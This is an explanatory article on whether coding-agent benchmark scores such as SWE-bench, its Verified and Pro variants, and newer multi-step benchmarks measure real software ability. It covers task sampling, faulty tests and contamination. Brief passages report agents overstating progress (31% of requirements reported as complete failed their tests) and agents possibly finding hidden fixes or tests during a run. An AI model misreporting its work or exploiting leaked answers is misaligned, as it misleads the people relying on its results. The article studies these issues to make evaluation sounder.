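# Validity of Coding-Agent Benchmarks

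## How a coding-agent score is made and the five questions it raises

A coding-agent benchmark is a fixed set of software tasks with an automatic check for each one. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read, edit and execute code without a person directing every step. Researchers run an agent on the tasks and publish its pass rate, the share of tasks on which its work passes the check. AI companies report pass rates in model announcements, and software teams use them to choose between products. The scores have also had a role in safety policy. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the company was using one such benchmark, SWE-bench, among its tests of whether a model is reaching a risky degree of autonomy.

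Many choices go into a pass rate, even though it looks as simple as an exam mark. The easiest way to see them is to follow one task from start to finish.

### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from work that programmers have already done. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, users open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. Someone who has written a fix submits it as a pull request, and the maintainers merge it into the project if they approve it.

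A user of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, once reported that HuberRegressor, a routine for fitting a line to data with outliers, crashed when the input consisted of true/false values. The library's ordinary linear regression converts such values to numbers. A contributor wrote a fix, added a test for it and opened pull request 13328, which the maintainers merged.

To turn this episode into a task, the researchers split the pull request in two. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the test patch. All other changes became the gold patch, the reference solution, which here uses an option in an input-checking function that the library already had. The researchers then restored the repository (the project's code and its history) to its base commit, the state just before the fix, and ran the relevant test files without the gold patch and then with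 it. One test, which fits the routine to true/false data, failed without the patch and passed with it. This fail-to-pass test checks whether the bug is gone. Nine others passed both times and serve as pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, which check whether the fix has broken something that used to work.

Jimenez and colleagues applied this procedure to about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. About 11,400 of these had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. The researchers then ran the tests and kept 2,294, discarding every candidate that would not install, had no fail-to-pass test, or had tests that called a function introduced by the gold patch, since nobody could guess that function's name from the issue.

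The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository at the base commit, but not the gold patch or the tests that came with it. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools, manages its context and determines when it must stop. In 2023 the harness was minimal. The researchers selected files for the model and asked for a patch in a single reply. Given the scikit-learn issue and the file to edit, Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote a small helper function that converts true/false values to decimal numbers and called it from the fitting routine, a less tidy fix than the gold patch.

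The grade depends on whether the tests pass, not on how tidy the patch is. The evaluation runner, a separate program from the harness, restores the base commit, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. Those tests are the verifier, the part of a benchmark that determines whether the agent has solved the task. All ten had to pass, and they did with Claude 2's patch. A patch scores zero if it cannot be applied or if a test is missing from the log afterward.

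A task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, had the opposite result. The issue was that a heading was wrongly formatted when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had fine-tuned for such tasks, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. As a result, a test that runs with the setting off failed.

Each task is scored as solved or unsolved, with no partial credit. Given the right files for every task, Claude 2 produced 1,078 patches that applied. Of these, 110 solved their task, 26 fixed the issue but broke something else, and 471 had no effect that the tests could detect. The 26 and the 471 all score zero, and the overall score is 110 out of 2,294, or 4.8%. A single result can also rest on little evidence. The median task has 51 regression tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so whether an issue counts as fixed often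 depends on one test that someone wrote with a particular fix in mind.

### Verified and Pro

OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench understated models' abilities because some tasks were nearly impossible to solve from the issue alone. In 2024, it had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers per task. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and to what extent the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded any task that received a 2 or 3 from any reviewer on either scale. This screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged the tests in 61.1% of tasks and the issue text in 38.3%, and many tasks had both problems. From the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, chose the rest at random, and released 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

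Verified therefore has the same projects, tests and grading rule as the original benchmark, and differs only in which tasks were selected. The selection alone raised scores substantially. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and, in the best harness OpenAI tried, 33.2% of Verified. An easier mix of tasks may explain part of the increase, but the rate also rose among tasks of equal difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks from every level. Only 45 of the 500 tasks need more than an hour. Later audits still found faulty tests in Verified, and OpenAI stopped using it for its strongest models in 2026.

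Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, set out to build a harder successor at the data company Scale AI. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects and fall into three sets:

- a public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, which anyone can download;
- a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which Scale keeps private so that it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks;
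- a commercial set of 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups, on which Scale publishes scores but not the code.

The public tasks cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, whereas SWE-bench covered only Python. They are also bigger, with an average gold patch that changes 107 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines across 1.7 files in SWE-bench.

The agent also gets more to read. Deng and colleagues started from pairs of consecutive commits (saved states of the code), so a task no longer needs a tidy issue behind it. People wrote the problem statement from whatever commit messages, pull requests and issues existed. They added a list of requirements, drawn up with the hidden tests in view, and where necessary the names of the functions that the tests would call. A correct solution is then less likely to fail over a detail that nobody mentioned. But as Deng and colleagues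 acknowledge, the score now reflects how well an agent carries out a detailed specification and no longer covers working out what the writer of a vague bug report meant.

OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases, but a model's familiarity with public code would also produce such a gap, and these scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

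### Tasks that do not begin as issues

In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) looked up which coding benchmarks were reported by the makers of three recent models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE were reported for all three, and neither takes its tasks from GitHub issues.

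Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a container, an isolated computing environment. Many of the tasks have little to do with changing a software project, so there is often no repository to restore and no merged pull request to take tests from, and someone has to write the tests along with the task.

DeepSWE consists of 113 tasks for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. The tasks, and the tests of how the software should behave, were written for the benchmark rather than taken from the projects' history. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), the reference solutions were never added to the projects, so an agent cannot have learned them from the projects' public history.

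Each way of making tasks involves a tradeoff. A task based on an issue reflects a change that someone wanted, and its tests come from a person who knew the code. But its solution is on the public web, and its tests were written to check one fix rather than all possible fixes. A task written from scratch avoids both problems, at least until it circulates, but its realism depends on its author's sense of what programmers do.

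### From an ability to a score

Researchers cannot observe programming ability directly, so they have to infer it from something observable, using a theory of how the two are related. In the study of measurement, such a quality is called a construct, and validity is the degree to which evidence supports the inference. A pass rate can be perfectly repeatable and still lack validity if it measures something other than the ability people take it to measure. To gather evidence of validity, researchers can, for example, check whether the tasks cover the different sides of the ability or whether the scores predict other results that should go with it.

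Benchmark makers often don't state the construct. Berndt and colleagues could analyse eight of the nine benchmarks on their list, and found an explicit construct in only two. For the other six, they had to infer it from the tasks. Seven of the eight report a pass rate, regardless of the ability each is meant to measure.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, put the requirement into two equivalences:

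the agent has the target ability ⇔ it succeeds at the task ⇔ the verifier returns a positive verdict

They call the left-hand equivalence task validity. It fails when a task is impossible as posed, so that even a capable agent cannot succeed, or when a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability being tested. For example, one benchmark of customer-service tasks includes requests that the airline's rules forbid, and an agent that does nothing gets those right. The right-hand equivalence is outcome validity, or verifier validity. It fails when the verifier rejects a correct solution (a false rejection) or accepts a wrong one (a false pass). Dan and colleagues state the same condition for a single task, requiring that every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. If both equivalences hold, an agent gets a positive verdict exactly when it has the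 ability. Real agents make random mistakes even on work they can do, so a benchmark can only approximate this.

Getting from ability to headline involves more steps than these two equivalences cover. Zhu and colleagues start from a target ability that the benchmark's makers have already picked, whereas a published claim usually concerns something wider. They treat the step from that ability to the wider claim, along with training contamination (a model's exposure to the tasks or their solutions during training), as matters that the makers should report on, outside the equivalences. There is a case for keeping contamination out of the left-hand equivalence, because the equivalence describes a task, while contamination depends on the task and the model together. A model that remembers the answer succeeds without the ability, so the same task can be a fair test of a model trained in 2023 and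 a test of memory for one trained in 2026. Neither equivalence specifies a date, and both concern the agent, which is a model plus a harness, although headlines tend to name only the model.

### "This model solves 70% of software issues"

Suppose a company publishes that sentence based on an agent that passed 350 of 500 tasks built the way SWE-bench's were. How much we can conclude from it depends on the answers to five questions.

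Do the tasks represent the work? In the original SWE-bench, 1,236 of the 2,294 tasks come from two projects, the web framework Django and the algebra library SymPy. Deng and colleagues counted 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified that need a change of only one or two lines. If the imagined benchmark is like that, the 350 passes are still valid, but "software issues" has to be narrowed to something like "small, clearly described repairs in a dozen Python libraries". A bank could learn little from the score about how the agent would handle its payment system, and nothing about whether the agent can judge which of two reported bugs matters.

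Verifier errors can raise and lower a score at the same time. Suppose 40 of the 350 accepted patches are wrong and 60 of the 150 rejected ones are right. The agent has then solved 370 of the 500 tasks, or 74%, rather than the published 70%. The score is off by only four points, but the verifier has misjudged 100 tasks, a fifth of the benchmark. If it made a different mix of errors on a rival model's patches, that model could rank higher or lower for reasons unrelated to its skill.

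Some of the agent's solutions may also have come from memory or a search. Its model may have seen the merged fixes in training, or the agent may have found the fix or the tests while it worked, which is run-time leakage. Zhu and colleagues cover run-time leakage under task validity, since it comes from a badly sealed test environment. Suppose that 100 of the 350 solutions were remembered or looked up. The share of issues the agent could have solved unaided would then lie somewhere between 50% and 70%, because it might have worked out some of those 100 itself. The company's customers care about new issues, for which there is no fix to remember.

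The words "this model" raise the question of the harness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro in two harnesses. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 50.5% with a bare command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's own Codex. OpenAI had reported 57.7% for the same model. A score has harness clarity when its report states clearly whether the score is for a model, a model in a given harness or a whole product. Without this clarity, a customer who buys access to the model and uses it in a different harness has no particular reason to expect 70%. Dan and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning every score to a system, meaning a model, its reasoning setting and its harness.

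"Solves" is in the present tense, but a benchmark measures performance at one point in time. A score has temporal validity if it still supports the same conclusion after the models, the software and the work have changed. The 70% may have been a fair summary in the year the company measured it, but later models will have trained on more text about those 500 tasks, and the company may have replaced the model behind the product's name. High scores also make faulty tasks matter more. When Claude 2 was solving fewer than one task in twenty, a few dozen faulty tasks hardly affected anyone's ranking. Claude Opus 5 now fails four of the 642 tasks in the repaired public set of SWE-bench Pro. This is saturation, where the leading systems score so close to the practical maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them, and a handful of bad tests would be enough to reorder the top of the table.

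## Do the tasks stand for real software work?

A program must be able to grade every benchmark task, and that requirement determines much of what gets into the sample. SWE-bench kept roughly one pull request in forty, and each filter excluded a kind of work as well as shrinking the sample.

Keeping only merged pull requests leaves out the changes that maintainers rejected, and so the work of recognizing that a change is a bad idea. Requiring a linked issue leaves out work that began in a meeting or a chat. Requiring a change to the test files leaves out much documentation, visual design and configuration, which programmers often edit without writing a test. Requiring a fail-to-pass test excludes refactoring almost by definition, because refactoring reorganizes code without changing what it does.

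OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified fairer by dropping vague issues, but this narrowed the sample further, since the benchmark can't test how an agent handles an unclear issue. The agent also starts after people have made most of the decisions, because once an issue has a merged fix and a test, they have already agreed that the problem is worth fixing and what the right behavior would be.

### Broad abilities, few measures

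Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of the ability that people use it to measure. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park would have this problem. The table lists the ability that Berndt and colleagues recorded for each of the eight benchmarks they could analyse, and the metrics used to measure it. They could not analyse a ninth, FrontierSWE, because it had too little documentation.

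| Benchmark | Ability | Named by its makers? | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | Yes | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software engineering | Yes | Pass rate |
| SWE-Atlas | Software engineering | No, inferred | Pass rate, rubric-set pass rate |
| FrontierCode | Coding | No, inferred | Pass rate, weighted rubric score |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software development | No, inferred | Pass rate |
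| SWE-bench Multimodal | Bug fixing | No, inferred | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line use | No, inferred | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | Web development | No, inferred | Workflow accuracy |

Six of the eight benchmarks rely on a single number. The other two add a rubric, a list of criteria for qualities that tests can't easily check. FrontierCode's rubric includes whether a change stays within scope and follows the codebase's conventions.

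When an agent's code passes a set of tests, that is evidence the agent can implement a change. As Berndt and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish that the agent can understand requirements, design a software architecture, review someone else's code or maintain an existing system. SWE-Atlas covers some work beyond implementation, with 124 questions about how a codebase works, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks. But the launch report for GPT-6 Astra included only the questions.

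A score can also reflect things other than the ability being tested, such as project size or programming language. To check for this, a reader needs information about each task. Of the seven benchmarks whose task data Berndt and colleagues could examine, six record which project a task comes from, four record its language and two record its difficulty. Benchmarks also record the same attribute in different ways. To record difficulty, Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need, while SWE-bench Pro only flags some tasks as hard. SWE-Atlas sorts tasks by activity, and SWE-bench Pro sorts them by area of knowledge, such as databases. These gaps and differences make it hard to work out why a model does well on one benchmark and badly on another.

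The study is preliminary. A single author extracted the constructs with help from a language model, and another reader might have chosen different labels. Berndt and colleagues also didn't audit how each benchmark's makers had validated their tasks. Their findings show where evidence is missing, but they don't show that any of the scores is wrong. To learn how much the parts missing from the tasks matter, researchers have to add them back and measure how the scores change.

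### Requests as people write them

People usually explain much more in a GitHub issue, which they write for strangers, than in a request to a coding agent. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 sessions between open-source developers and their agents. They took the first request from each session, discarded those that weren't usable software tasks, and compared the remaining 718 with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

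A language model sorted the content of each request into categories. For a bug, these were the problem, the desired behavior, the steps to reproduce it, the user's software environment and anything else. For a new feature, they were the feature, the reason for wanting it and anything else. In 88% of the real requests, the developer gave only the problem or the feature, sometimes with an extra such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark problems gave so little information. The difference in length was smaller. Real requests averaged 1,427 characters, while the averages for four benchmarks ranged from 1,672 to 2,776.

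Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark problems to match the real requests in their mix of information and casual style. They left the code, the reference solution and the hidden tests unchanged, so any change in the score had to come from the request. The solve rate across seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with drops ranging from 4.0 to 8.0 points. It fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests.

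Removing one type of information at a time from an issue showed which parts had been helping. Removing the description of the desired behavior lowered four models' scores on bug fixes by 8.0 points on average. Removing the reproduction steps, the environment and the miscellaneous details together lowered scores by only 1.8 points, and the casual wording made no consistent difference.

The 6.4 points are hard to interpret, though, because the hidden tests still accept only one behavior. If a developer asks an agent to stop a program from crashing on empty input, the agent could make the program return an empty result or show a clear error message. Without the original issue, it can't be sure which the tests accept. Some of the drop may therefore reflect missing information that no agent could have supplied. In practice the developer would see the wrong choice and correct it in the next message,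 but the experiment allowed only one request. It also left out the strongest models of the time, which may be better at guessing what people want.

### Work that builds on earlier work

Every SWE-bench task begins with code that human developers wrote and tested, and ends after one change. But when a developer uses an agent for weeks, each new request builds on whatever the agent did before. To study this, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, made BOBA-Bench from the histories of 140 Python projects. It has 280 chains of 20 requests, and each chain retraces a stretch of real development.

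Language models wrote the requests from the tests that the developers had added. The agent receives one request at a time, in a fresh conversation, and works on the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results, and the chain continues even if the work is wrong. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all of its tests.

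Ten models completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time and 51% of the chains. An agent with a 95% chance on each of 20 independent requests would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. In the experiment, agents completed 39% of the chains without failing a request or breaking a test along the way. In another 12%, something failed or broke, but the damage was gone by the end. Most of the fall from 95% to 51% is therefore what one would expect from requiring 20 successes instead of one, and doesn't by itself show that agents get worse as they go.

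A different comparison gives better evidence that mistakes spread. Cuadron and Gupta had agents attempt the same request on the developers' own code and on code with an earlier mistake that nobody had pointed out. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher on the faulty code. When the agent's earlier work had passed its tests, the success rate on the next request was only one point lower on average than on the developers' code.

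That second result is relevant to *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which argues that one-shot benchmarks hide design problems that appear only when someone has to extend the code. Across 20 requests, in projects that were often small, undetected mistakes did far more harm than poor design. Poor design might take more than 20 requests to become a burden. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* supports the broader concern about one-shot benchmarks. On 963 pull requests from six Python projects, testing each change in isolation overstated agents' ability by up to 20 points.

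BOBA-Bench also tests code review, one of the activities that Berndt and colleagues listed as missing. Cuadron and Gupta showed the models finished implementations and asked whether they were correct. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was hard because the wrong implementations were ones that an agent had already submitted as finished. Still, the same models completed 95% of single requests, so a high score for writing code is poor evidence of an ability to review it.

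A score from single requests describes how an agent performs when someone checks each change before asking for the next. Even a crude check helped in the chains of requests. The completion rate rose from 51% to 59% when the researchers told agents "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair.

### Work among colleagues

Programmers in a company often need information that their colleagues know but haven't written down. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 101 assignments, each based on a different real repository, in a simulated software organization with 26 colleagues. Each colleague has set responsibilities and knows only part of what the agent needs. In such simulations, language models often play the colleagues. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent starts with a note of a little over 200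 words, and the requirements for an assignment are spread across six colleagues on average. The agent has to ask for these requirements, reconcile conflicting answers and write code that passes hidden tests.

The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. According to Cornelißen, GPT-6 Astra completed eight and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven.

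When Lei et al. gave two models all the requirements at the start, instead of having them collect the requirements from colleagues, their pass rate on individual tests rose by about 16 points, but the number of completed assignments stayed the same. Collecting requirements was therefore difficult, but it wasn't the only obstacle. An agent that gets four fifths of a long list of requirements right still fails the assignment. Agents also lost track of their own progress. They didn't return to questions that a colleague had put off, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests.

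Nobody knows how well people would do on these assignments. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such benchmarks, including SWE-CoWork, and found that only CoworkerBench had people take the agent's role and reported their scores. Human developers might also miss one requirement out of many, in which case the 8% figure would be weaker evidence about agents than it seems.

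Scores also depend heavily on the design of the simulated company. Wong (2026), in *ORGWorld*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of 56 simulated workdays, each with 15 colleagues and nine business systems, although 13 of the 18 models tested stayed below 20%. The two results don't contradict each other, because ORGWorld tests general office work and some different models. But neither figure can be taken as the share of work that agents can do in companies generally.

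### Success without the ability

Task validity also requires that an agent fail if it lacks the ability being tested. The best-known counterexample is a set of airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In these tasks, a customer asks to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The right response is to refuse, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

An agent that refuses a request leaves the booking in the same state as an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It could neither look up a booking nor read the rules, yet it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. Any agent's score on those tasks has to be compared with that 38%. An agent that scores 45% may understand the airline's rules fairly well, or it may be only slightly better than one that does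 nothing.

An empty patch can't pass SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests, but a patch that does very little might pass if the tests check very little. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for 100 tasks written by practising engineers. Before a task is released, its reference solution must score 1.0, and both the untouched repository and a change with no effect must score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with sample patches, some deliberately lazy or adversarial, which the grader must classify correctly.

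These checks catch only shortcuts that someone thought of in advance. To find others, Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents solve only the hard tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut, and if agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible. Neither method detects an agent that remembers the solution or finds it during the test, because the patch itself is good.

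### Ranking models with a narrow set of tasks

People often use a benchmark to find out which of two models is better, or whether this year's models are better than last year's. Much of this criticism matters less for that purpose. The tasks don't have to be a fair sample of software work, because an error that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change which model scores higher.

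A benchmark can compare models fairly despite leaving out some kinds of work if the models that do better on its tasks also do better on the work it leaves out. RealSWE provides a partial test of this. When Kim and colleagues replaced the detailed issues with realistic requests, the best model stayed first and the three weakest stayed in the same order. The order changed among four models in the middle, whose original scores were within 1.7 points of one another. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking a model that cost about two and a half times as much per task. So the original benchmark separated strong models from weak ones well enough, but it was a poor guide to choosing between models with similar scores.

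The BOBA-Bench results are less reassuring. On single requests that started from human-written code, the ten models all scored between 93.2% and 96.5%. On the chains, they ranged from 39.2% to 66.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both, but Kimi K3 went from a tie for second on single requests to ninth on the chains, and GPT-6 Astra went from last to third. The differences on single requests are probably too small to be a good basis for ranking models. When all the models can do the narrow task, their scores on it give little indication of how they differ on the wider one.

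Some abilities may not improve as models become more capable in general. In CoworkerBench, which covers everyday office work as well as programming, Barres and colleagues compared models' results with a broad index of AI capability. The correlation was 0.87 for most of what they checked but only 0.30 for keeping information confidential (1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none). If part of a programmer's job is also only weakly correlated with general capability, rising scores on bug fixes won't show whether models are improving at it.

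Berndt and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that would support a broader reading of a score. The first is factor structure, meaning whether models that do better on one kind of task also tend to do better on others, as they would if the results reflected one underlying ability. The second is the stability of the scores. The third is prediction, meaning whether a higher score now goes with better results later on something the benchmark didn't test.

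Such evidence is easy to misread when it covers models from several years, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Almost any two benchmarks will agree that a 2026 model beats one from 2023, even if they measure quite different abilities. Comparing models released at about the same time is a harder test, and closer to the choice a software team faces. A team could randomly assign its incoming requests to two such models, record how many changes its developers keep and how much time they spend on repairs, and check whether the model with the higher benchmark score does better. It would have to repeat this periodically, because the work people give agents changes.

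## Tests that reject correct solutions

An agent can complete a realistic task correctly and still fail the benchmark's tests. SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro check an agent's work with tests that a programmer wrote for one particular fix, to confirm that it worked and to catch later changes that broke it. If a test relied on a function that only this fix contained, it did no harm, because no other solution had to pass. In a benchmark, agents that have never seen the fix must pass the same test, and their solutions may be correct without containing that function.

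OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces the problem to how open-source projects work. Contributors and maintainers often decide what a change should do over a long exchange of comments, so the issue, the merged code and the tests don't always match. The agent sees only the issue. In one task from the original SWE-bench, a scikit-learn user noticed that a function accepts an option called "copy" but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. An agent could reasonably make the option work, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning for the option, in the exact words that contributors chose while discussing the pull request. OpenAI cited this task in 2024 as nearly impossible for an agent to solve.

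### Unstated details and unstated behavior

Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't state, while underspecified prompts omit behavior that the tests check. Either fault can cause a solution to fail even though it meets every requirement in the prompt. OpenAI at first called these faults "narrow tests" and "wide tests", respectively. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of each.

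The tests for pylint-4551 are too strict. Pylint, a code checker for Python, comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which programmers use to declare what kind of value a variable holds. The contributor who fixed this wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the new test file imports that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent reads the type hints in some other way, or gives its function a different name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. The agent then fails the task even if its diagrams are exactly what the user wanted. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to discard tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the gold patch, and OpenAI's reviewers screened the tasks again for Verified, but pylint-4551 got through both times.

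The underspecified prompt is in sympy-18199, which concerns a function called nthroot_mod. Given a, n and p, the function looks for numbers x that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a evenly, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. With a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, for instance, it should return 0, because 289 is 17 × 17. An agent can fix this by adding the missing root. But the original pull request closed three issues, and the prompt contains only one of them. The contributor had also extended the function to values of p that aren't prime, for example. The tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

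It isn't always clear which of the two faults a task has. In an astropy task, the issue asks for an error message that tells the user which required columns are missing, but the test accepts only one exact sentence. The wording could be called an implementation detail or unstated behavior. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, cover both faults with one criterion. Tests are overspecified if they would reject any of the correct solutions written by competent developers who know the project and have read the prompt, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix.

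### How many tasks in Verified are faulty?

After the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It chose 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every reported fault. The review found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). About 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for behavior that the prompt did not mention, and 7 had other problems. A model may still pass some of these tasks by guessing the missing detail or remembering the merged fix.

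The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the tasks by how often o3 failed them, and tasks whose tests reject correct solutions are especially likely to end up in such a sample. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of Verified's 500. That share is a minimum by the reviewers' standard, since they didn't examine the other 362 tasks. Tests that o3 usually passes could still reject a correct solution that o3 never tried.

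Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, examined all 500 tasks for a more basic fault, a pull request that doesn't match its issue. They read the discussions around each change and looked for later corrections. In 68 tasks (13.6%) they found a mismatch, and some tasks had several:

- In 30 tasks, the merged fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug, and developers had to correct it later. The benchmark still uses it as the reference solution.
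- In 22 tasks, the pull request did more than the issue asked for, as in the SymPy example.
- In 18 tasks, people supplied missing details or changed the request in a discussion that the agent doesn't see.
- In three tasks, an earlier pull request had already done part of the work.
- In one task, the astropy example, the test requires exact wording that the issue doesn't give.

Not all of these 68 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. An incomplete fix may come with tests that check too little, and an agent benefits when part of the work is already done. However, Wang and colleagues counted an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for missing information. This rule relies less on a reviewer's opinion, but it misses issues that were clear to a maintainer and unclear to everyone else.

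In their results, the mismatch rate also varied widely with the sample. Of the 34 tasks that none of the 131 agents on the leaderboard had solved, 41.2% were mismatched, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Human screening also seems to have reduced mismatches in Verified. The researchers found them in 44.3% of the 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym, which was built in a similar way but without that screening.

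### OpenAI's audit of Pro

Deng and colleagues tried to prevent false rejections in SWE-bench Pro. They added requirements and function names to the prompts, ran the tests on the gold patch several times to find unreliable ones, and had people remove tests that were irrelevant or too broad. OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement for Verified in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing the 731 public tasks.

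An automated filter read the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews then covered those 286. In one, AI agents examined each task several times with access to the project's code, so they could run the tests and see whether the code made up for something missing from the prompt. A researcher read their findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion from the prompt, the tests and the gold patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the faults into four main categories:

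- overly strict tests;
- underspecified prompts, where nobody could reasonably infer what is missing;
- low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions can pass;
- misleading prompts, which contradict the tests or point toward the wrong behavior.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* illustrates its last category with an example from OpenLibrary, an online library catalog. The prompt specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

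The engineers were more likely than the agent-assisted review to call a task broken and to find several faults in it. They differed most on low coverage, which was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI's overall estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken includes low coverage, which leads to false passes rather than false rejections. Without low coverage, the two estimates are much closer, at roughly 25% for the engineers and 23% for the agent-assisted review. Both could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

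When Dan and colleagues repaired Pro, they found 141 tasks whose tests require something the prompt never states and 15 whose prompt contradicts the tests. One task from the security scanner vuls asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. In the hidden test, the application's name is unreadable and its folder is called Sample.app. The prompt told agents to keep names exactly as they found them, so they reported "Sample.app", but the test expects "Sample". No system had solved this task in the original benchmark. Once the prompt said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved it. This shows that the missing instruction had stopped capable agents, which is better evidence of a fault than a reviewer's opinion.

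### Why the estimates disagree

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found far fewer false rejections in Verified. As a side check in a study of whether maintainers would merge agents' code, it had maintainers review 31 patches that the tests had rejected. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them (3.7%).

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) came out in between. Brand and Denain, of the research institute Epoch AI, found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved. They reviewed 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, from which they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge every task by the question about competent developers, and counted a task as faulty only if both models judged it faulty.

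| Source | What they examined | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Rejected patches for 27 issues | A maintainer would accept the patch | 1 of 27 issues |
| Brand and Denain | Tasks that five top submissions all failed | Unclear issue or overly restrictive tests | 14 of 40 tasks |
| OpenAI | Tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | Serious fault in the tests or prompt | 82 of 138 tasks |
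| Wang and colleagues | All of Verified | Pull request doesn't match the issue | 68 of 500 tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All of Verified | Tests would fail some reasonable solution | 117 of 500 tasks |

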